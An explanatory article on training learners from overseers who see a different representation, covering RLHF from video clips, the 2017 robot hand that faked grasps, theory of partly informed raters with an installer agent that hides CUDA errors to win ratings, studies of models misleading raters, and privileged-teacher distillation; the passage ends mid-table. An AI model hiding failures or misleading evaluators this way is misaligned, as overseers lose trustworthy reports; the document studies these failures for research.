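# Training learners on judgments made from a different representation

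## How a judgment travels from one view to another

Many machine-learning systems, here called learners, train on verdicts about their own behaviour from an overseer, which may be a person or another model. The overseer and the learner often receive different representations, or views, of the same event. For instance, a person may watch a video while the learner receives a list of joint angles. The learner must then apply a verdict made from one view to another. The verdict often keeps its meaning, but sometimes the meaning changes.

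In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind announced a method for training robots from human opinions, in which people watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it "only appeared to be grasping it", as OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) puts it. The raters had trouble judging depth on the screen, so they approved what looked like a grasp, and training reinforced that behavior. OpenAI described this as a policy that tricks its evaluators. That is a fair description of the result, but the method doesn't require the robot to have any notion of evaluators.

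### Clips for the raters, numbers for the reward model

A robot's policy is the part of its software that chooses actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many attempts so that it collects more reward, a number that scores how well things are going. Nobody has a ready-made formula for scoring a backflip, and no person could score every moment of practice. OpenAI's simulated robot practised for about 70 hours to learn a backflip, while the human evaluator worked for less than an hour and gave some 900 judgments. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the evaluator's choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

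Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set it up as three processes that run side by side. The policy acts and produces recordings. A person compares pairs of clips from those recordings, each one to two seconds long, and picks a winner, declares a tie or passes. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit all the choices so far. To do the fitting, add up the predicted reward over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

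exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Two options with equal total predicted reward each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the higher option's chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula allows the reward model's input to differ from what the person sees, and in eight of the paper's tasks it did. These tasks used simulated robots that hop, walk, swim or run, a four-legged "ant", a reaching arm and two balancing pendulums. The raters, mostly contractors, watched clips lasting a second and a half. The reward model, a small network with two layers of 64 units, received the simulator's variables, such as positions and velocities, together with the robot's actions. OpenAI's post gives an idea of this input by printing a reward formula that its staff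 wrote by hand for the hopping robot, in which the robot's height is the first number in a list. In the paper's seven Atari games, the reward model instead received small images of the game screen, the same input as the policy, and the researchers blacked out the score so that the model could not infer the reward from it.

The transfer from video to numbers went well. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human choices were between half as efficient and just as efficient as perfect simulated ones, except on the ant, where they were better. The instructions to the raters explain much of this. Raters were told to prefer the hopper clip in which the robot's centre moved to the right, and the reaching-arm clip in which a green dot stayed close to a red dot. A person can see these things in a second and a half of video, and a network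 can compute them from positions and velocities. Christiano and colleagues also removed the tasks' standard penalty on large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, because torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor".

In the pendulum task, the camera's field of view could affect the learned goal. The pendulum sometimes drifted off the side of the screen. Raters could press a "can't tell" key for clips they could not evaluate, and the researchers discarded those comparisons. But if one clip showed a pendulum that had not fallen and the other showed no pendulum, raters were instructed to prefer the first. A reward model that receives the cart's position can learn from such choices that some positions are bad, when they are only outside the camera's view.

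The grasping hand is not one of these eight tasks, and OpenAI does not specify in its short account what input the hand's reward model received. The hand shows that a camera angle can fool raters, and the eight tasks show that verdicts on video can train a model that never receives video, but connecting these findings requires an argument.

An overseer can also provide more than verdicts. In distillation, a student model trains to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, which may be actions, answers or scores. The same mismatch arises when the teacher has information the student lacks, as when an expert has access to the full state of a simulator.

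### Less, more, or something different

Either the expert or the learner may be better informed. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, notes that a human expert often has much richer senses than the robot, but the robot may record what it senses more accurately and at a higher rate.

The overseer sees less than the learner when the learner's view is enough to reconstruct the overseer's, but not the reverse. An example is a person who judges from one camera while the learner receives the exact coordinates of everything in the scene. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a formal theory of such raters in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The overseer sees more when the overseer's view contains the learner's plus additional information. Osa and colleagues give the example of a person who walks around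 an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss. The robot learns to make the same detour even when nothing is in the way. The overseer and learner may also each see something the other doesn't. Someone watching a robot fold a towel sees the creases, while the robot's joint sensors register a resistance that no camera shows. Real robots with human raters are probably in this last situation most of the time.

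The harm also depends on which side sees less. An overseer who sees less than the learner gives some wrong verdicts, and the learner has enough input to copy those errors precisely. An overseer who sees more than the learner gives sound verdicts, but the learner cannot detect what they depended on. Both problems can occur together when each side lacks something the other sees. A gap does harm only if the right verdict depends on the missing information. For example, the hopper's raters saw far less than the reward model received, but this did no harm.

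### Why a learner settles on the average rating

Suppose a learner receives identical input for ten situations, and the overseer approved seven of them. The learner has to give all ten the same score, because its input offers no way to tell them apart. If training penalises the square of each error, the score with the smallest total penalty is the mean, 0.7. A flexible enough network with enough ratings ends up doing this for every input it can receive:

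score(v) = average rating over all situations in which the learner's view is v.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the rating but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that least-squares fitting converges to this average. Fitting to comparisons, as in the 2017 work, gives a slightly different result, ranking each option by how often it beats the others, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count.

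The two rankings can disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In an example with invented numbers, the information gives 80 per cent of users one point of annoyance and the other 20 per cent twenty points of benefit. Its average value is +3.2, but an answer that includes it loses four out of five comparisons to one that leaves it out. A model fitted to ratings would therefore keep the information, while one fitted to comparisons would drop it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by averages from comparisons alone.

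The disagreement disappears when verdicts are yes or no. A yes beats a no and any other pairing is a tie, so an option's win rate rises with its share of yeses. The following example therefore uses yes-or-no verdicts.

This example uses the robot hand again, with invented numbers. There are 100 clips in which the gripper is closed. The hand holds the object in 50 and misses it in the other 50, but 40 of the misses look like grasps on camera. The raters approve whatever looks like a grasp, so they approve 90 clips. Two reward models train on the raters' verdicts. One receives the positions of the hand and the object, and the other receives only the fact that the gripper is closed.

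| Clips | Number | Raters' verdict | Score, given positions | Score, given only "gripper closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps | 50 | yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| Misses that look like grasps | 40 | yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| Visible misses | 10 | no | 0 | 0.9 |

The first model's input shows that the hand is empty in 40 of the approved clips. The model still learns to reward those 40 misses along with the 50 grasps, because it is trained to match the raters' verdicts, and the richer input helps it copy their mistake more exactly. It would match every fresh verdict from the same raters, but it is wrong about whether the grasp succeeded in 40 clips out of 100.

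The second model cannot tell the clips apart, so it gives them all 0.9, including the ten that the raters rejected. That score is right only for this mix of clips. A policy that closed its gripper on nothing every time would still receive 0.9.

Real reward models will be less exact than this. A small network trained on a few hundred comparisons may not learn the exact region where the hand hides the object from the camera, and what it learns instead could be better or worse than the raters' judgments.

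### Why optimisation favours the easiest rewarded behaviour

In the example, the position-based model gives a real grasp and a convincing miss the same score. Reinforcement learning therefore favors whichever one the policy can produce more easily. A grasp requires the hand to be at the right height, distance and angle, with the fingers closing around the object, while a convincing miss only requires the hand to be somewhere along the line from the camera to the object. An untrained policy will produce convincing misses by chance far more often than grasps.

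One can put this more exactly. Many training methods include a penalty for straying from the initial policy, and with such a penalty the best achievable policy has a simple form:

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Two outcomes with equal reward get the same multiplier, so their ratio never changes. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the initial policy grasps the object in 2 per cent of attempts, produces a convincing miss in 20 per cent and fails visibly in the rest, and that training multiplies the weight of anything rewarded by 100. The trained policy then grasps in about 9 per cent of attempts and fakes it in about 88. Real success has more than quadrupled. Somebody who plotted only the success rate would think that training was working.

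Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed something close to this with an automated rater. They trained a policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot video. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, and openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings hardly changed. On a physical arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 8.3 per cent before training and 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's reward.

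Wrong-drawer openings could become more common without outscoring right-drawer ones. Luo and colleagues derive a rule from the formula above that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the attempts it can replace, and most early attempts were failures with low scores. Those failures also masked the problem in the usual accuracy check. A random success outscored a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer opening only 54 per cent of the time. On a second task, stacking cubes, the researchers used the rule to predict which of three layouts would go wrong, and wrong-cube stacks in that layout rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

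This is good evidence about optimisation but weaker evidence about views. Robometer's error was in how it scored what the frames of the drawers showed, whereas in the case of the hand the picture itself was misleading. But a policy will exploit a wrong reward in the same way wherever it came from.

### Repairing the rater's view

OpenAI addressed the problem with the hand by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to estimate depth. OpenAI says in its post that this addressed the problem but gives no figures. In the example, the lines lead evaluators to reject the 40 convincing misses they had approved, and a reward model that receives positions can then learn to distinguish misses from successes. The model already had the necessary input but lacked correct labels.

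The main safeguard in the 2017 method was to keep collecting new comparisons while the policy trained. Christiano and colleagues did this because a reward model fitted once at the start led to odd behaviour. In Pong, for example, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which made the rallies very long. New comparisons correct a reward model's errors about what the raters want, but they don't correct the errors a rater makes by looking through the same badly placed camera.

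Luo and colleagues similarly repaired their automated rater's view. They re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its starting position, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Without any new labels, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9. The method requires a scene that can be re-rendered.

### Vision-language models as raters

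By 2025 and 2026, the rater in robotics was often a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers usually give the model some frames from the recording and the instruction the robot received, then ask whether the robot succeeded or how far it got. A model that scores finished attempts in this way is called a judge. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained the judge in *RoboReward* on about 45,000 scored examples to grade whole videos from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). Because robot datasets contain mostly successes, they made many of the failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil or by cutting the video off early.

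Such grades can train a real robot, though human rewards worked better in tests by Lee and colleagues. They started from a policy that moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5 per cent of trials and opened a drawer in 10 per cent. Rewards from a human raised these success rates to 75 and 90 per cent, rewards from their model to 50 and 80, and rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to 10 and 45. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the three sources of reward ranked in the same order on both tasks.

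*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models judge whether a robot has succeeded at a task, using 2,197 recorded attempts by many robots, drawn from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, released in 2025, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing would score 0.5, and 0.77 means roughly one wrong verdict in four. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60.

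The mistakes that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected manually tended to be false successes, and one closely resembles the 2017 robot hand case. A gripper had failed to close on some grapes. From one camera the grapes appeared to be between the jaws, but two others showed them still on the table. The judge received all three pictures and answered that the task had succeeded. An extra camera, the obvious fix for the robot hand case, is therefore not enough if the judge fails to reconcile the pictures. Cropping the recording to the region that decides the outcome helped a little, raising the best model's score by 2.3 points. To counter the same bias, *VLAW* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of false successes, though a stricter threshold can also reject real ones.

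Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 automated evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including cases in which the camera view needed for the judgment was missing. None of the evaluators signalled that the view was missing, whereas the raters of 2017 had a key for clips they could not judge.

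## An installation log: a rater who sees less than the agent

A rater who sees only part of what happened has to guess the rest. Lang and colleagues base their theory of partly informed raters on this guesswork and apply it to a software agent that installs packages on a user's computer. The agent has access to the whole machine, while the rater sees only a log of the messages that the agent's commands printed. Chatbot users were already rating with partial information in 2024. Someone who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up had not seen the web pages it consulted, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback.

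The agent's task is to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The drivers always install, and CUDA installs with probability p. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, run the CUDA installer normally, or run it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards any error messages. A success appears in the log either way, but a failure appears only if the agent ran the installer normally. If the log mentions only the drivers, either the agent stopped there or CUDA failed and the agent discarded the error.

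The rewards are 1 for the drivers, 10 for CUDA and −5 for a failed installation, with an extra penalty r if the agent hid the failure. Adding them up over an attempt gives its return:

| What happened after the drivers | What the log contains | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | drivers only | 1 |
| CUDA succeeded | drivers and CUDA | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | drivers and an error | −4 |
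| CUDA failed, error discarded | drivers only | −4 − r |

### What a log is worth to the rater

The rater's belief is a probability for each history that could have produced the log. Here only one number matters, the probability h that a drivers-only log conceals a failure. The rater values such a log at the average of the two possible returns, weighted by belief:

h × (−4 − r) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − h(5 + r).

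In general, write B(s′ | o) for the rater's belief that history s′ lies behind log o, and G for the true return. The apparent return of a history s that produces the log o(s) is then

G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

The rater's choices between two attempts follow the same formula as in the 2017 method, with apparent returns in place of total rewards. A standard reward model receives the machine's full state and treats the rater's choices as if the rater had seen it too. With unlimited comparisons, the model learns the apparent return up to an additive constant, and training then searches for the policy with the highest average apparent return.

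An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return falls below its true return, or zero if it doesn't. If r = 1 and a rater thinks a hidden failure is as likely as not, the rater values a drivers-only log at −2. The rater overestimates by 3 if the agent hid a failure, because the true return is then −5, and underestimates by 3 if the agent simply stopped, because the true return is then 1.

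### When hiding errors looks best

Running the installer with or without error messages makes a difference only when CUDA fails. A visible failure is worth −4 to the rater, and a hidden one is worth 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding therefore looks better whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r).

The threshold does not depend on the chance of success. With r = 1 it is five-sixths, so a rater has to be more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a concealed failure before training stops favouring concealment. The threshold is lower for a rater who minds hidden failures more, falling to 50 per cent at r = 5 and 10 per cent at r = 45.

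With r = 1, h = 0.5 and CUDA installing half the time, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy after the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install, errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 |

Training picks the policy that discards errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy has both a larger average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than a reference policy, here the truly best one. The policy that discards errors meets both conditions, with an overestimation error of 1.5 against 0 and an apparent value of 4.5 against 3.5. This can happen without the agent intending anything, as with the robot hand.

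A more suspicious rater would fix this case but can make another worse. If CUDA installs less than a third of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. Suppose it installs one time in ten, and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a log showing only the drivers hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but it produces such a log, so the rater values it at −4.4. Installing with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Discarding the errors looks slightly worse to the rater than showing them. Training therefore selects an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because the rater can tell from a visible error that the agent didn't hide the failure.

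This is overjustification, where a policy has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference policy but a lower true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire hour-long weekly meeting going through last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the project suffers because fifteen minutes would have been enough and the rest of the hour could have gone to planning.

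However suspicious the rater is, the agent learns the wrong policy when CUDA's chance of success is between zero and a third. Stopping always leaves a log that shows only the drivers. Installing CUDA with errors discarded leaves the same log if the installation fails and a record of success if it works, so it always looks better to the rater than stopping.

### When verbose logging looks best

In a second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The agent can add the flag `--verbose` to produce a long record of the installation. The rater dislikes reading this record, so using the flag carries a penalty of r.

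Measured against stopping after Python, installing NumPy is worth 5, failing visibly costs 1, and a success with the long record is worth 5 − r. Let d be the rater's trust, the probability that a log without any mention of NumPy conceals a success. Such a log is worth 5d, and the three policies look like this to the rater:

- stop: 5d
- install with default logging: p × 5d − (1 − p)
- install with verbose logging: p × (5 − r) − (1 − p)

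Default logging is truly the best choice when NumPy is likely enough to install, yet it can never look best. When it works it leaves the same log as stopping, and when it fails it leaves an error. The contest is between stopping and verbose logging, and stopping wins if

d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

For p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. A rater with 90 per cent trust trains an agent that stops after Python and gets credit for NumPy. This behaviour has an apparent value of 4.5 and a true value of 0. A rater with 10 per cent trust trains an agent that logs everything, which has a true value of 1.5. Default logging would have been worth 2.

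Having the rater compare logs in a cleverer way would not always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no rule the rater could follow leads training to the best of three actions. The best action normally looks the same as a second, inferior one, but it occasionally slips into the third, which looks different. If the rater prefers the shared look, training settles on the second action, because it never slips. If the rater prefers the other look, training settles on the third.

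In both installation tasks, Lang and colleagues also trained agents on a simulated rater's choices, varying the belief and the penalty. For CUDA, the behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula. For NumPy, it matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent used verbose logging although the formula predicted that it would stop.

### Why one of the two failures must occur

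The theorem applies whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal and would not select the truly optimal policy. Compared with the optimal policy, the selected one then exhibits deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For any single attempt, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the apparent return minus the true return, because at least one of the two errors is zero. Averaging over a policy's attempts gives

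average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent value − true value.

The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the optimal one, because training maximised apparent value, and a lower true value. Both sides of the equation are therefore larger for the selected policy, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

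The agent that stops after Python does both. With 90 per cent trust, default logging has an average underestimation error of 0.25, because the rater isn't quite sure that a quiet installation succeeded. Stopping after Python removes that error but adds 4.5 of overestimation.

This argument does not depend on how people form beliefs, but the earlier result that RLHF maximises apparent value rests on demanding assumptions. What happened must fully determine the log, the rater must choose by expected return in the way described, and comparisons must be unlimited. The reward model must also treat the rater as having seen everything. Real people do not average over possible histories, and Lang and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice as in their model. It also arises in direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

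The theorem does not give the size of the loss. In the CUDA example with r = 1, the true loss is half a point. But if the rater strongly dislikes hidden failures (r = 45) and puts their probability at only 5 per cent, the same choice loses 22.5 points.

The assumption most open to challenge is that the rater's belief stays fixed while the agent changes. If the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, the apparent value of every policy would equal its true value. A rater who has learned that this agent always discards errors, for example, reads a drivers-only log as a failure. Real raters fall somewhere between fixed belief and perfect reasoning. Someone who knows that CUDA often fails to install might well grow suspicious after fifty logs without a single error, but a person who rates only one log can't notice that pattern.

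### Evidence from trained language models

Several experiments have produced the same pattern outside these small examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) traces a number of them, starting with the robot hand of 2017, to false beliefs in the overseer. Cloud and colleagues (2024) used a simulated overseer that could not tell whether the agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), a language model altered a file without its simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then took a checklist to be complete.

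In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), human raters evaluated answers to questions and solutions to programming tasks, and came to overestimate how well the models performed. These raters lacked time or expertise rather than access to an error message. A line of code that nobody has time to check can mislead in the same way as one that nobody can see, but the remedy may differ. More time or training could help raters check the code, but neither would recover an error message that the computer discarded.

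### What remains unknown when the belief is known

The problem arises partly because the reward model treats a judgment of the log as a judgment of the machine itself. If the learning system is instead given what the rater saw and exactly what the rater believed on seeing it, it can infer which returns would explain the ratings. This sometimes recovers the rater's true values, but not always.

From enough comparisons, the system learns the return the rater expects from each log, up to a constant, but not the returns of the individual histories that could have produced it. The rater's choices stay the same if any function G′ whose belief-weighted average is zero for every log is added to the true return. The only other restriction is that G′ must come from rewards on individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity and prove that it is exactly what remains undetermined.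 In their notation it is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** maps returns on histories to the rater's expected returns on logs, and **Γ** maps rewards on states to returns on histories.

The CUDA task has a harmful ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. The ratings therefore determine only the average reward of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, rewards of 9 for an ordinary success and 11 for one with errors discarded would produce the same ratings as the true rewards of 10 and 10. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, those alternative rewards make the honest installer worth 3 and the concealing one worth 3.5, which reverses their true ranking. More ratings of the same kind can't show which rewards are correct.

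The NumPy task has no ambiguity, because the agent can fail visibly both with and without Python installed. The difference in value between those two logs is the value of having Python, which lets the system calculate what stopping after Python is worth. Only the value of a silent success is still unknown. If the rater has 90 per cent trust and values the silent log at 4.5 more than stopping, the success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. Timing can also help, as in a case from Lang and Forré's predecessor theory where two states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time, which is enough to tell their rewards apart.

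### Four tests with a known belief

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that includes the rater's belief in the fitting. They used a simulated rater, set r = 1, and gave both versions the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of attempts. In each setting, all ten training runs ended in the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Truly best | Ordinary RLHF | Belief modelled |
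|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | 50% hidden failure | install, show errors | install, discard errors | install, discard errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 90% hidden failure | stop | install, show errors | stop |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 90% quiet success | default logging | stop | default logging |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 10% quiet success | default logging | verbose logging | default logging |

Modelling the belief gave the optimal policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary RLHF gave it in none. But the theory leaves both CUDA settings ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. Only the two NumPy settings are left as evidence for the method, and both relied on a belief that the experimenters wrote themselves.

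Modelling the belief can also do harm. Suppose two actions look alike and are equally good, and a third, visibly different action is better. Ordinary RLHF correctly chooses the third. A system that models the belief learns only the average reward of the two lookalikes, so it may assign one a huge reward and the other a huge penalty, then choose the first.

Lang and colleagues prove that, where no ambiguity exists, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. How small the first error must be depends on the case. The NumPy rater with 10 per cent trust values the silent log at 0.5 more than stopping. A system that assumes 20 per cent trust values a quiet success at 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 instead of 5, and goes back to verbose logging. In this example, any assumed trust above 12.5 per cent has that effect.

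Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a related error on the learner's side, when the learner must infer the hidden state from noisy observations. Part of their bound on the reward error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but another part comes from the learner's imperfect model of its surroundings, and more comparisons don't remove it. The bound also requires earlier hidden states to quickly lose their influence on later ones. The installation tasks don't meet that condition, because the result of a command is certain but depends on what the agent has already installed.

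### Belief models that need not be exact

Nobody can write down the probabilities a person assigns to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré therefore replace histories with features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple or insecure. The features the rater perceives in an attempt may differ from its true features. The rating is a weighted sum of the perceived features, and the system has to find the weights.

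In one of their examples, a person rates four pieces of code, missing a security flaw in one and noticing none in the other three. The ratings then don't show how much the person minds security flaws, so even a reward function that favours such flaws fits the data perfectly. Adding a fifth piece with a security flaw that the person notices determines how much weight the reward function should give to these flaws. The person still misses the flaw in the earlier piece, but that no longer matters if the system knows that they missed it. The rater therefore needs to notice each kind of flaw only some of the time.

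The system's model of the rater can also be inexact, as long as it "covers" the true one, meaning that for any values the rater might hold, it can reproduce both the true returns and the rater's ratings. If a covering model also leaves no ambiguity, the inferred return is correct. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, where the rater doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored or rotated. A model that tracks every position separately still recovers the right return if it assumes that mirrored and rotated scenes earn the same reward. Without that assumption, the ratings no longer determine the return.

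For practical use, they propose using the internal representations of a large neural network as the features. They would train a reward function that is linear in those features while giving the network only what the rater read, then use that function to score the full record. In the installation task, the reward model would learn from logs that a failed installation is bad, and could then recognise a failure in the full record even if the agent had discarded the error. The one difference from ordinary RLHF is that the reward model receives no more information than the rater does during training.

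The proposal requires the network to misread what the rater misreads. Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of the plan and did not test it. Even when the only problem is missing information, a network might interpret a silent log differently from the rater.

### Inspecting some attempts in full

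A cheaper option is to show raters the full state in only some cases. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing these expensive ratings with cheap ratings of the log, and cite Mallen and Belrose (2024) on how to divide a budget between the two.

The number of full inspections needed depends on how the learner combines them with ratings made from the log. For the CUDA rater with r = 1 and h = 0.5, a hidden failure scores −5 on full inspection and −2 from the log, while a visible failure scores −4 either way. If the reward model averages the scores, the agent stops benefiting from hiding failures only when the average for a hidden failure falls below −4, which requires full inspection of more than two-thirds of such attempts. If the system keeps the full inspections separate and gives them priority over ratings from the log, far fewer could be enough. Full inspections would also remove the ambiguity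 about successes, since a rater who sees the command can tell whether the agent had arranged to discard errors. An automated judge with access to the machine's hidden state might make such inspections easy.

### Asking the model what it knows

The agent's network may contain the information that the log lacks. If the rater could ask whether CUDA had failed and get a truthful answer, the situation would be close to full observation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu pose the problem of getting such answers in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Their standard example is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A thief can take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, and a person watching the screen approves. A model that predicts what the camera will record may well represent the theft internally, and the task is to get the model to report the theft.

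Training on questions and answers is also limited by what the log shows, because people can mark an answer only when they know the truth themselves. On those questions, a model that answers from its own information and a model that reports what a person would conclude from the log give the same answers and receive the same marks. Their answers differ only when a failure is hidden from the rater, who then needs help but cannot mark the answers.

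Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved in 2024. It also involves translating between the network's internal concepts and the rater's, which may not match. Other researchers have looked for the answer in the network's internal activity instead of its output. Lang and Forré cite experiments in which a linear readout could sometimes predict whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false, though researchers disagree about how to interpret such readouts.

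## Simulator experts: a teacher who sees more than the robot

In the installation tasks, the rater saw less than the agent. Training in simulation usually reverses this. A simulator holds the exact position, speed and contact forces of every object, so researchers can train an expert on those numbers and have it teach a robot that will have only cameras and joint sensors. They call the expert's extra input privileged information. Such a teacher is rarely wrong about a situation, but its correct answer may depend on something the robot cannot sense.

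### Learning to act first and to see second

The teacher first learns from the simulator's true state through reinforcement learning. The simulator then renders camera images of the same moments, and the student learns to produce the teacher's actions from those images. This second stage is a form of distillation, and it needs no human labelling because the simulator supplies both the state and the image for every moment.

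The student can learn from recordings of the teacher, a method called behaviour cloning. A small error may then put the student in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it makes further errors. DAgger instead lets the student act and labels each situation the student reaches with the teacher's action.

*Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to city driving. The teacher "cheats" by seeing the street layout and the positions of all other road users, while the student receives only camera images. The student was the first system to complete every task in the original benchmark for the CARLA driving simulator, and it committed about a tenth as many infractions as the best earlier system.

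Joonho Lee and colleagues later used the recipe to train a four-legged robot to cross difficult terrain (2020). *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) counts this robot among the recipe's successes. Song and colleagues think the recipe trains quickly because the teacher has already learned to act, so the student only has to learn to see.

An action label is a judgment in a narrow sense. If the student steered left and the teacher's label is "right", the label shows that the student's choice was wrong and gives a better one. That is more information than the raters of 2017 provided by picking the better of two clips, though it doesn't show how much worse the student's choice was. The label is also a judgment about what to do when one knows the true state, whereas the student needs to know what to do after seeing only the images. The two answers agree whenever the images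 contain all the information that matters to the choice.

### A robot dog that could not see the obstacles

Amiri, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *PriPG-RL*, trained a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, to cross a small arena with six cylindrical obstacles. The teacher was a planning program that received the position and size of every obstacle. The student received only its own coordinates and the goal's, four numbers in all. In simulation, the trained student reached the goal in 100 per cent of test runs. A rival method that phased out the planner's guidance during training reached it in 35 per cent, and ordinary reinforcement learning without the planner failed. The student's paths were 1.06 times the straight-line distance, slightly shorter than the planner's at 1.10. A real Go2 running the student's policy then avoided all the obstacles and reached the goal, but the paper gives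 no success rates for this demonstration.

The student robot could avoid cylinders it had no way of detecting because they stood in the same places in every run, so it could learn from its coordinates alone where not to walk. Only the teacher had information about the cylinders, but that information never changed, so the labels for any given spot were consistent. If the cylinders moved between runs, the right label for the same four input numbers would change too, and the student couldn't know which label applied.

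### The lighthouse

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a minimal case in which the hidden information does change. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor whose squares are numbered from −N to N. The goal is at one end, chosen by a fair coin flip. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The student remembers everything it has seen and done but can see only i squares in each direction.

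A sensible student would pick a direction and walk until it could see the end of the corridor. If the goal was there, it would walk on, and otherwise it would turn round. The teacher never searches like this because it already knows where the goal is.

Consider what the student learns in the middle of the corridor. In half of the training runs the label there is "left" and in the other half it is "right", while the student's view is the same. If the student chooses "right" with probability q, its average penalty under the usual loss for imitation is

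−½ ln(q) − ½ ln(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = ½. So the student flips a coin at every step until an end comes into view, and then heads for the goal. This is the averaging described earlier for reward models, applied to actions. If the output were a number (−1 for left, +1 for right) and the penalty were the squared error, the student would learn the average, 0, and stand still.

A walker that flips a fair coin at each step needs (N − i)² steps on average to get N − i squares away from its starting point.

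| Policy | Average steps to the goal | With N = 10, i = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, which knows where the goal is | N | 10 |
| Best policy for the student's view | 2N − i | 19 |
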